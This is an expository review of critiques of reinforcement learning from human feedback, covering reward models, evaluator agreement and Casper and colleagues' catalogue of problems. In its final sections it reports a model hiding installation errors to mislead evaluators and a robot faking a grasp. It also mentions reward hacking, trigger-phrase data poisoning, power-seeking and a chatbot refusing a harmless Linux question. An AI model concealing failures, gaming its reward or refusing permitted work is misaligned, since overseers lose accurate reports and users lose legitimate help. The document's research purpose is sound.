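# Critical reviews of reinforcement learning from human feedback and what they say about alignment

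## What is RLHF, and why do many surveys treat it as alignment itself?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare two or more of the system's outputs and pick the best. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores outputs accordingly. The system is then trained further to produce output that scores well. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the main way companies fine-tune large language models before release, and names GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples.

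Alignment is an older and broader term than RLHF. It refers to the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people intend and value. Since about 2023, many survey papers that promise an overview of alignment have covered little besides RLHF and its descendants, and a newcomer who learned the field from them could fairly conclude that a model is aligned once it has been trained with RLHF. A smaller group of reviews, the best known by Casper and 31 co-authors, treats RLHF as one fallible tool and catalogues the ways it fails. Most of the dispute concerns details of the method, so this report explains the method first.

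### Why a pretrained model needs more training

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers begin with pretraining. They feed the network trillions of tokens and adjust its parameters so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. Written out, pretraining maximises

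average over positions t of log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where π is the model and x is the text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that every token carries the same weight in this objective, whatever its quality. A line from a medical textbook and a line from a hoax pull on the parameters equally hard. The result, in their words, is a model "optimized to continue its training distribution, not to follow user instructions".

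A purely pretrained model may well answer "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Spain?", because such questions often come in lists on the web. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Huawei's research laboratory, describes an attempt to measure this tendency. AlShikh and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish "answer-like" from "continuation-like" output, and found that LLaMA, a model from Meta, needed about 8,000 example instructions before most of its output was answer-like. Pretrained models also pick up whatever the web contains. *Large Language Models* (Minaee, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) lists toxic, harmful, misleading and biased text among the things that models tend to produce when they have only learned to predict words.

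The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them with the same next-token objective. This is enough to make a model that merely continued text answer prompts instead. But according to the Huawei paper, the model is trained on only the best answer to each prompt, so it learns nothing about how a worse one compares. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two other drawbacks of demonstrations in reinforcement learning in general: a learner that imitates a person struggles to outdo that person, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would like a machine to adopt.

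The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for each. But nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a good summary or a kind reply. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count overlaps with a reference text, and their scores can be a poor match for what readers like. A crude formula also encourages reward hacking, in which the system earns reward in ways its designers did not want. RLHF instead learns the reward from human judgements, on the theory that people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write or define one.

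### Step one: collecting comparisons

Two groups independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011 (Akrour and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues). Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and the name RLHF appeared around 2021 and 2022. The template for language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022 and used as the basis for ChatGPT. *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Salesforce, describes InstructGPT's training method in detail.

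OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Labellers who had taken part in training agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group agreed on 77.3%. The Salesforce paper calls these rates notably high. They may be high for a hard judgement of taste, but random choices would agree half the time, and the labellers disagreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs.

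Casper and colleagues describe the step more abstractly. A human has desires consistent with some reward function, the model produces an example, and the human gives feedback that depends on those desires, the example and random noise. They add that real feedback differs from this in several ways. The next step still relies on this description, because it looks for one function that explains everybody's choices.

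### Step two: fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a language model too, fine-tuned so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The data, however, contain no numbers, only choices. Something has to connect the two, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt x and two answers, A and B,

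P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 3.2 and B a score of 2.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73% of the time. Scores of 103.2 and 102.2 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If w marks the answer that the labeller preferred and l the one that lost, the loss to minimise is

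L = − average over pairs of log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

The penalty is small when the winner already scores well above the loser and grows quickly when the scores point the wrong way:

| Score difference | Predicted preference | Loss if the labeller agrees | Loss if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

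Score differences in the formula add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The formula therefore cannot represent circular preferences, and the Salesforce survey counts this inability to absorb inconsistent labels as a defect. The score difference also depends on how many labellers prefer an answer, not on how much better the answer is. If 73 labellers in 100 pick A, the loss is lowest at a difference of almost exactly 1, whether A is slightly better in a way most people notice or vastly better in a way a quarter of them miss.

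A 73% preference is also noisier than it sounds. Two people who each independently choose A with that probability will agree only 61% of the time. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers therefore points to a somewhat stronger typical preference, around 84% if every pair were equally hard.

OpenAI chose one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it to train policies of several sizes. A version with 175 billion parameters fitted held-out comparisons better, but its training was unstable and using it to train the policies took far more compute.

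### Step three: optimising the policy

In reinforcement learning, the thing being trained is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model, and its action is a whole answer. The developers draw a prompt, let the policy write an answer, score it with the reward model, and change the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. Because the reward model stands in for the labellers, the loop can run without people, on far more answers than any team could read.

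Left alone, this loop would chase the score wherever it led, including into text unlike anything the labellers had compared. So the objective contains a charge for moving away from the model as it stood before this step, written π₀:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here y is an answer written by the policy π. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and for InstructGPT the best values lay between 0.01 and 0.02. Even at 0.02, the policy can move far from π₀, because one extra point of reward offsets a log-ratio of 50. Over an answer of 200 tokens, the policy could make each token about 28% more probable than π₀ did, on average, before the penalty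 outweighed that extra point.

Over all possible policies, the exact solution to the objective is π₀(y | x) multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If optimised perfectly, RLHF would therefore reweight its starting distribution by the score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Other variants keep the reward model but use an AI system to make the comparisons.

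InstructGPT's training objective also included a term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. OpenAI added it because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tasks. Researchers call this decline the "alignment tax", a name that equates RLHF with alignment.

### How the method surveys define alignment

The Huawei survey appeared in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT. It describes alignment as making models meet "human expectations", and the failings it wants to fix are misunderstood instructions, biased content and invented facts. Its chapters follow the order of an engineering project, from collecting instruction data to training and then evaluation. RLHF takes up part of the training chapter, alongside supervised fine-tuning, ranking methods such as DPO, and ways of saving memory. Because most of the models it compares had received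 only supervised fine-tuning, the survey strictly speaking equates alignment with fine-tuning of any kind, and treats RLHF as the more advanced form. The difficulties it reports are that good data is expensive, PPO is hard to stabilise, and language models acting as judges favour whichever answer they read first. The closing chapter on challenges calls for better data management, work on languages other than English, comparisons of training methods on a fixed budget, and more human involvement in producing data and in evaluation. It does not list whether human expectations are the right target among the challenges.

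Minaee and colleagues wrote a general survey of language models, so alignment gets one subsection, between instruction tuning and the methods for sampling text. It opens with the broadest definition of the three, "the process of steering AI systems towards human goals, preferences, and principles". It then covers RLHF, the same method with AI feedback, DPO, and a relative of DPO that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. Minaee and colleagues call these the most popular approaches, which was true, but the subsection mentions no other type of approach. They discuss limitations one chapter later, under a different heading. There they write that models have no memory between prompts, vary from run to run, go out of date, cost a lot and hallucinate, and they list RLHF among the ways to reduce hallucination.

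The Salesforce survey of July 2024 goes furthest in treating RLHF as alignment itself. It carefully compares more than thirty papers along thirteen axes, grouped under reward model, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimisation. One axis is whether a method separates supervised fine-tuning from "alignment" or merges the two, which makes alignment the name of a training stage. The technical chapters present each limitation along with a variant that repairs it. For example, judges favour long answers, so some methods correct for length, and the KL penalty reduces variety, so others use a different measure of distance. Limitations also appear in a closing list of seven future directions, which include testing newer methods on larger models, speeding up one family of algorithms and knowing when to stop iterating. The current version of the survey has dropped the word "alignment" from its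 title, which is now *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combine goal and technique when they write of aligning models with human intentions "by preference learning". Two works from 2025 continue this habit. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* describes an "alignment phase" with RLHF as its founding method. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* adopts "human expectations" as the meaning of alignment, though it first warns that the meaning varies with field and period.

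### How the equation arises

No survey argues that RLHF is alignment. Surveys come to treat the two as the same through a series of substitutions, each reasonable on its own. The first appears within two paragraphs of the Salesforce survey's introduction, which replaces human values with human preferences without discussing whether they differ. The introduction says it is essential to align models with human values because models can give criminals instructions, and it calls RLHF a groundbreaking technique for doing so. It then says the field lacks a review of methods for aligning models with human preferences.

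Researchers then need a way to measure preferences, and the one available is to have people choose between pairs of outputs. The Bradley–Terry model converts these choices into a score, and the policy is trained to raise it. "More aligned" now means a higher score, and any technique that fits the comparisons better counts as progress in alignment. Minaee and colleagues, for example, describe a reward model that rates outputs by people's "alignment preferences" and a model that learns from "larger and more aligned models", as though alignment were a quantity like size.

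To evaluate answers to open-ended questions, the Huawei survey recommends pairwise comparison by people or by a strong model, and describes rankings that use Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Elo's formula for the expected result of a game is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units, with a score difference of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points. The same kind of judgement and the same equation are therefore used both to train the model and to evaluate it. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will make the model more confident, and the evaluation will record an improvement. Tests with known answers avoid this problem, and the surveys list many, though they mostly cover knowledge, mathematics and code. The Salesforce survey questions whether mathematics problems reveal much about alignment and recommends a common leaderboard built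 on tests of truthfulness and toxicity, which people's preferences do not settle.

This usage predates the surveys. InstructGPT's stated aim was to align models with the intent of their users, and the preferences of people reading the answers are decent evidence of whether a model meets that narrower aim. The laboratories were also more guarded about the wider aim of aligning models with human values than later summaries suggest. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, set out to align general-purpose systems with "human preferences and values" and took a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a step on the way, but added that "we are not claiming to have achieved this goal!" Surveys of technique had little reason to repeat such caveats, because their readers wanted to know which loss function to use. For that purpose, "alignment" works well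 as the name of a stage between supervised fine-tuning and release, but it can mislead readers into thinking that a model that has been through the stage is aligned.

### Surveys that kept the wider meaning

Many authors in the same years defined alignment more broadly. The largest counter-example is *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which defines the aim as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values" and names robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as its objectives. Its four main parts cover learning from feedback, whether good behaviour persists in situations unlike training, assurance (ways of checking a trained system, from safety tests to inspecting its internals), and governance by companies, states and outside auditors. Assurance and governance shape the requirements for the next round of training, so the survey treats alignment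 as a repeating cycle that no single training run completes.

RLHF belongs to the first part, where Ji and colleagues call it "a typical solution" that faces many challenges. They discuss its limits in the opening chapter, before presenting any method: annotators bring their own cultural biases and sometimes mislabel on purpose, some tasks are too hard for them to judge, and a single reward model may not be able to represent the values of a varied society. They also hold that a system can learn the wrong goal even from a perfectly specified reward. If so, even a perfect reward model would leave part of the problem unsolved. Someone who defines alignment as agreement with preferences has no way to describe that possibility.

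Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, allow for the same possibility by dividing the subject into outer alignment, which is choosing the right training objective, and inner alignment, which is whether the trained model actually pursues it. They also cover interpretability and deliberate attacks. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) organises its material by goal. It treats following instructions, satisfying preferences and holding values as separate targets, so that success at one is not mistaken for success at all three.

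Kaufmann and colleagues devote a whole survey to RLHF but do not equate it with alignment. They present RLHF as a branch of reinforcement learning with uses in robotics and games as well as chatbots, and alignment as a separate problem that it may help with. They write that whether it does help is debated, because the system might learn to steer its human teacher towards feedback that is easier to satisfy, or to exploit mistakes in the teacher's judgement. They refer readers to Casper and colleagues for the details.

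## Who wrote the critical reviews, and how do they sort the problems?

Kaufmann and colleagues refer their readers to a review that appeared as a preprint in July 2023, the same month as the Huawei survey. Stephen Casper of MIT and Xander Davies of Harvard led the writing, 25 others contributed, and five academics advised. Most of the 32 worked at universities, and none listed an affiliation with a company whose chatbot the review discusses. Their facts about commercial training, such as who the human evaluators were, therefore came from what OpenAI, Anthropic and others had chosen to publish. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the journal version in December 2023.

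They started from the fact that chatbots trained with RLHF still leaked private information, invented facts and were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Research and product teams knew about many of these failures, but few people had written a systematic public account. In a summary of the review, Casper added that companies had missed many of the failures in their internal safety evaluations, and admitted to growing less certain that the use of RLHF in deployed models was a sign of a healthy field.

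### A catalogue drawn from 250 papers

Casper and colleagues read more than 250 papers and sorted the problems by the step of RLHF in which they arise. They ran no experiments, so each entry is only as strong as the work it cites. They support the claim that evaluators overlook errors with studies that counted the errors people missed, and they cite both experiments and proofs for reward hacking. The claim that trained models tend to seek power starts from theorems about optimal agents and is extended to chatbots by argument, not proof. Other entries, such as the claim that good feedback costs more than bad, hardly need a study.

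Besides the catalogue, the review contains a revised description of the feedback step. The usual description, which the previous section gave in words, looks like this with H for the person, x for the output, y for the feedback and ε for the noise:

x ~ π,  y = f(H, x, ε)

Casper and colleagues replace this in an appendix with

H₁, H₂ ~ a population of people
x ~ s(π, H₁, c₁),  y = f(v(π, x), H₂, c₂)

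Here H₁ is the person who helps to produce the example, perhaps by chatting with the model, and H₂ is the person who judges it. They may be different people, and c₁ and c₂ are the circumstances in which each of them acts. The function v represents what the judge can see, which may leave out part of what happened, as a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene does. The new equations have no noise term, so disagreement between two judges comes from differences between the people or their circumstances, rather than from chance as in the Bradley–Terry model of the previous section. The revision better describes how companies collect feedback, but the appendix does not explain how to fit a reward model to it.

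### Arguments from history, engineering and theory

Two of the other reviews share an author, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI. The first, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), traces the premises of RLHF back to 1662, when the *Port-Royal Logic* advised weighing a good or an evil together with its probability. It separates assumptions, which theorists state openly, from presumptions, which practitioners adopt without stating them. The first four assumptions it lists are that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that reward maximisation has an optimal solution. The first presumption is that a learner can reach such a solution with finite data in a complex environment.

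Each premise made sense in the field where it began. Reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control engineering, where a designer can say exactly what success is, such as using the least energy, and where the same state and action always earn the same reward. Human preferences, by contrast, drift over time. Some economists doubt that anyone can measure them, because people also have preferences about their own preferences, and a few doubt that they exist at all except as a convenient way to summarise habits, norms and duties. The vocabulary is also misleading, because a "value" in reinforcement learning is a prediction of future reward, while a human value is usually a moral principle. Lambert and colleagues conclude that RLHF applies premises from control engineering to language, where nobody has shown that they hold. Like other arguments from origins, this conceptual argument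 is limited because a premise can be false in general and still do little harm in a particular product. Only measurements can settle how much harm it does.

The second review, Lambert and Calandra's position paper *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), starts from engineering practice. Its subject is "objective mismatch", a term from robotics and related fields. In those fields, a system may learn to predict how its surroundings respond and then use the predictions to carry out a task, but the most accurate predictor may not lead to the best performance. RLHF has three parts that developers optimise or measure separately: the reward model, the policy, and the tests they run on the finished chatbot. Developers tend to assume that progress on one means progress on the others. One of Lambert and Calandra's examples of this assumption failing is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to explain how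 to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program.

Lambert and Calandra report that reward models often reach at most 60 to 75% accuracy in predicting human choices on held-out comparisons, and they ask how much of the shortfall is avoidable. The agreement rates in the previous section allow a rough answer. If two labellers agree on 72.6% of pairs, a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single labeller between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. On similar data, a reward model at 75% may be near the limit, and one at 60% has missed much of what the labellers agree on. Their main point, though, is that even a reward model at the limit could be a bad target for training. They are the most hopeful of the reviewers. They treat the mismatch as a problem that better reward models and tests could solve, and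 they expect the solution to make chatbots safer and more useful.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, argue from the theory of reinforcement learning. The first two authors were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published the article in 2025. The first half analyses RLHF while accepting nearly all of its assumptions, and the second half surveys techniques. The analysis supposes, for the sake of argument, that a true reward function R*, which the article calls the "oracular reward", exists and captures what people want, that feedback reveals R* exactly for every labelled output, and that the reward model fits those points without error. The reward model can still be wrong everywhere else, because many different functions pass through the same points.

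To express how much "everywhere else" covers, they define two ratios:

κ = prompts with feedback / all possible prompts
ρ = outputs with feedback / all possible outputs to those prompts

Both ratios are tiny. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of Meta's first LLaMA models, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible outputs only ten tokens long, and a million labelled ones would cover about one part in 10³⁹. This alone proves little, because nearly all of those outputs are gibberish, and image classifiers work well after seeing a tiny share of all possible images. The small ratios matter more in RLHF because the policy trains against the reward model and can move towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Developers also cannot check the result against R*. They want a policy with a higher average R*, but they can compute only the average score from the reward model, whose accuracy is in doubt. Chaudhari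 and colleagues rely here on standard results about supervised learning, so their contribution is to show which failures remain even under the most generous assumptions.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, who wrote *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback? Contradictions and Limitations* (2024), come from ethics and system safety, the engineering discipline that studies accidents as failures of whole organisations as well as of parts. They criticise the goal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, arguing that these aims conflict, for example when a friendly, humanlike manner misleads users about what they are talking to. They also argue that a model's safety depends on the people and institutions around it, which training cannot supply. Their argument is conceptual and applies equally to training in which an AI system supplies the feedback. An extended version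 appeared in a journal in 2025.

Since 2025, some critics have looked for a single explanation of the failures that earlier reviews list one by one. They use formal frameworks to argue that the aims of RLHF trade off against one another, so designers have to relax some of them. They attribute sycophancy, amplified bias and the collapse of varied preferences to these trade-offs.

The reviews agree on a good deal, but not independently. Thomas Krendl Gilbert co-wrote both the 32-person review and the history. Lambert commented on a draft of the 32-person review, and Lambert and Calandra cite it for the limitations of RLHF, as do Chaudhari and colleagues. None of the reviews rests on new experiments. Their agreement shows that well-informed people find the same worries plausible, but the evidence for each worry has to come from elsewhere.

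### Twenty-three problems in four groups

Casper and colleagues divide the problems into those with the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, and the joint training of the reward model and policy. They label each problem "tractable" or "fundamental". The table uses the labels from the appendix where they explain their reasons, and marks the cases they call marginal.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
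|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | **6:** choosing representative evaluators and getting good work from them; evaluators' harmful biases; deliberate poisoning of the data; careless mistakes (marginal); evaluators who see only part of the situation; bias in how companies collect examples | **4:** tasks too hard for people to judge; people who can be misled; cost against quality; rich feedback against efficient feedback |
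| Reward model | **1:** the difficulty and expense of evaluating a reward model | **4:** one person's values do not fit a reward function easily (marginal); one function cannot represent a diverse society; misgeneralisation from correct labels (marginal); reward hacking |
| Policy | **4:** unstable reinforcement learning; vulnerability to deliberate attack (marginal); biases from pretraining; loss of variety in the output | **2:** bad behaviour in use despite correct rewards in training (marginal); a tendency to seek power |
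| Joint training | **2:** errors that build up as the reward model and policy shape each other's data; choosing how often to collect fresh labels | **0** |
| Total | **13** | **10** |

The main text of the September 2023 preprint gives different counts, 14 tractable problems and 9 fundamental ones. The counts differ because the misgeneralisation of reward models is listed as tractable in the main text and as fundamental in the appendix.

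The groups show where a repair would help. Casper and colleagues define the six policy problems as failures that can occur even when the reward accurately reflects human evaluations, so a perfect reward model would not fix them, and better algorithms for training the policy would leave all ten feedback problems in place. Half of the method surveys' effort goes into such algorithms and their loss functions, while eight of the ten fundamental problems lie in the feedback and the reward model.

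### What makes a problem fundamental

Casper and colleagues call a problem fundamental if overcoming it "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". They count a method as RLHF only if it includes all three steps described in the previous section, which excludes, for instance, training on people's written comments without a reward model. A method can therefore fall outside their definition and still depend on people's judgement of its output.

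One sentence in the preprint contradicts the rule. It says that better RLHF can ease many of the fundamental problems, but that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". The appendix repeats the sentence. The word "not" is almost certainly missing, because the next sentence advises developers to avoid these problems by not using RLHF or to compensate for them with other safety measures. The closing discussion and Casper's summary also state that RLHF cannot fully solve them.

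The appendix gives a brief reason for each label. Some tasks are too hard to judge because human intelligence is limited, so people cannot properly evaluate superhuman work on them. People can be misled because they are fallible, and training a policy for their approval pushes it to exploit their weaknesses. The two trade-offs in collecting feedback are unavoidable because long conversations and detailed annotations take more effort. The appendix explains both kinds of misgeneralisation in identical words, saying that no finite sample can perfectly represent an unlimited range of inputs and that the conditions of use always differ from those of training. Reward hacking stays possible as long as the reward model is imperfect, and power is useful to an agent whatever its goal. Better modelling helps to capture a single person's values, but nobody can model the full context of a judgement, and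 a reward function may be the wrong form for values.

The remaining case is the diversity of society, which is labelled fundamental for an odd reason. Casper and colleagues call the label trivial, because the problem is a limitation of alignment itself and any method would face it. Similarly, the argument from finite samples applies to all of machine learning, and the argument from cost applies to any method that pays people for careful work. The rule implies that overcoming these problems requires leaving RLHF, though doing so would not obviously be enough. The reasons about human judgement are more specific to RLHF.

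Casper and colleagues describe the division between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and five problems could fall on either side. They count careless mistakes as tractable because better working conditions would reduce them, though they admit that no one could eliminate them. They also count vulnerability to attack as tractable, though they note that certified protection against realistic attacks has proved intractable in practice. Better sampling can likewise reduce the misgeneralisation of reward models but not eliminate it, yet the appendix classes that problem as fundamental. If every problem that can be reduced counts as tractable, all five are tractable and the fundamental list shrinks to seven, whereas requiring elimination would make all five fundamental and lengthen the list to twelve.

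## Can people judge the answers they are asked to compare?

Evaluators can go wrong in three ways. They may make careless mistakes because they are rushed or bored, they may lack information that would have changed their minds, or they may have all the information they need and still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Casper and colleagues class the first two problems as tractable and the third as fundamental. Experiments since 2022 have measured all three.

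### Who the evaluators are

Most evaluators are contractors whom AI companies find through freelance marketplaces or data-labelling firms. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT through the marketplace Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, says the screening test for applicants mainly measured whether they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. Just over half of the labellers were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI published no such details for GPT-4.

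Labellers received written instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room. For potentially harmful requests, OpenAI instructed them to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from judgements made under different priorities from those used to test the final model.

In 2022, Anthropic chose evaluators who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, without considering agreement, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) traces the difference between this approach and OpenAI's to different views of the evaluator's role. OpenAI wanted people who would apply its researchers' judgement to more examples, while Anthropic treated evaluators as sources of evidence about a question its researchers had not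 settled.

Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay annotators per example, which rewards speed. OpenAI instead paid contractors by the hour for WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web. Contractors completed a paid trial of a few hours, and each comparison took about ten minutes. Five of the 56 contractors produced about half the data, according to *WebGPT* (2021), so a few people's preferences strongly influenced the reward model.

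By 2025 some projects were much larger and more demanding. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip company Nvidia collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Evaluators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Between three and five people judged each pair and gave a short written reason. They could search the internet but not use language models.

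### How often evaluators agree

The early studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that two evaluators, or an evaluator and a researcher, agreed on 63% to 77% of comparisons. Researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with one another at a similar rate, 73%. InstructGPT's labellers were at least consistent as a group. Reward models trained on comparisons from four fifths of them predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.6%, for the remaining labellers.

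Recent figures are a little higher. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% on 300 pairs, with ties allowed. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without language-model tools matched 76% to 81% of labels that the project had verified by hand.

Nvidia's figures look much better, but they describe the data after cleaning. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when evaluators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Nvidia's previous dataset, agreement started low but reached a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness after the project removed untrusted evaluators and kept only the three most similar judgements of up to five. HelpSteer3 reached 0.89 with similar filtering, which also discarded pairs on which even the three closest evaluators differed widely. Wang and colleagues credit both strict recruitment and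 filtering, but the published figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Filtering may also remove the hardest questions, where evaluators have most reason to differ.

Agreement also depends heavily on the material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which studies text labelling rather than answer comparison, found that subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares lay ratings of a chatbot's emotional support with those of two experts. On how well the replies soothed the user, the two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.80, while the average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at only 0.53. Individual lay evaluators probably agreed with the experts even less, because averaging smooths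 out individual quirks.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Two labellers who share a misconception will agree every time it applies, and both will be wrong.

Some evaluators' choices may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative, even when they have no opinion. Others have a steady opinion but interpret the question differently from how the researcher meant it. For example, one evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have real preferences between clearly better and worse answers, but they are concerned about judgements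 of harm, politics and values, on which alignment work increasingly relies.

### Slips, shortcuts and sabotage

Tired or hurried people make mistakes, and reading chatbot output all day is tedious and sometimes upsetting. Some evaluators also have a chatbot do the work, which defeats the purpose of asking people. Poor feedback can visibly affect how a model behaves. Chaudhari and colleagues recount that an early OpenAI summariser mostly copied sentences from the document, which OpenAI's researchers later blamed on low-quality feedback.

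Employers can address this with ordinary measures such as hourly pay, paid trials, second reviews and clear instructions. Nvidia's experience suggests that collecting data carefully helps. Reward models trained on its HelpSteer3 dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about ten points above the previous best. The data were also larger and more varied than before, so better evaluators may not explain all of the gain.

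An evaluator might also corrupt the data on purpose. Someone who can converse freely with the model could prefer harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, teaching the model to misbehave in response to that phrase. Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how feasible this was in RLHF, though similar attacks on supervised fine-tuning had worked with very few examples.

### Judging without the whole picture

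The best-known case of evaluators missing information comes from the 2017 work that brought preference learning to deep reinforcement learning. Evaluators watched short video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and chose the clip that looked closer to success. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the fix, which was to draw thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

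The same difficulty arises when a chatbot does part of its work out of sight. A user may rate an answer drawn from web pages that only the model has read, or a program whose installation log runs to thousands of lines. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that an evaluator who sees only part of what happened forms a belief about the rest, estimates the total value, and chooses between two outputs by the Bradley–Terry formula. RLHF fitted to these choices maximises the average value that evaluators estimate from what they see, which can differ from the true average value of what the policy does.

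Evaluators can overestimate or underestimate. Write E⁺ for the average amount by which they overestimate a policy's results and E⁻ for the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then for any policy π,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

When the policy that RLHF selects and the truly best policy are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the RLHF policy scores higher on J_obs and lower on J, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must then be larger too, so the RLHF policy produces more overestimation than the truly best policy, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better than it is, and the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible. A student overjustifies by spending an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was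 done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, using invented values, that a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a concealed failure −7, and no attempt at all 0. An evaluator who finds nothing in the log suspects a concealed failure with probability p and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried, so the estimated value is −7p. This is higher than −5 whenever p is below 5/7, or about 71%, so evaluators less suspicious than that will prefer the empty log and teach the assistant to hide its errors. Successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so they don't counteract this incentive.

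The proof assumes unlimited data, evaluators who do not know which policy they are judging, and a log that depends only on what happened, with no randomness. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved could correct for what was hidden. Real evaluators are less consistent than the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, and Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The same result holds for DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

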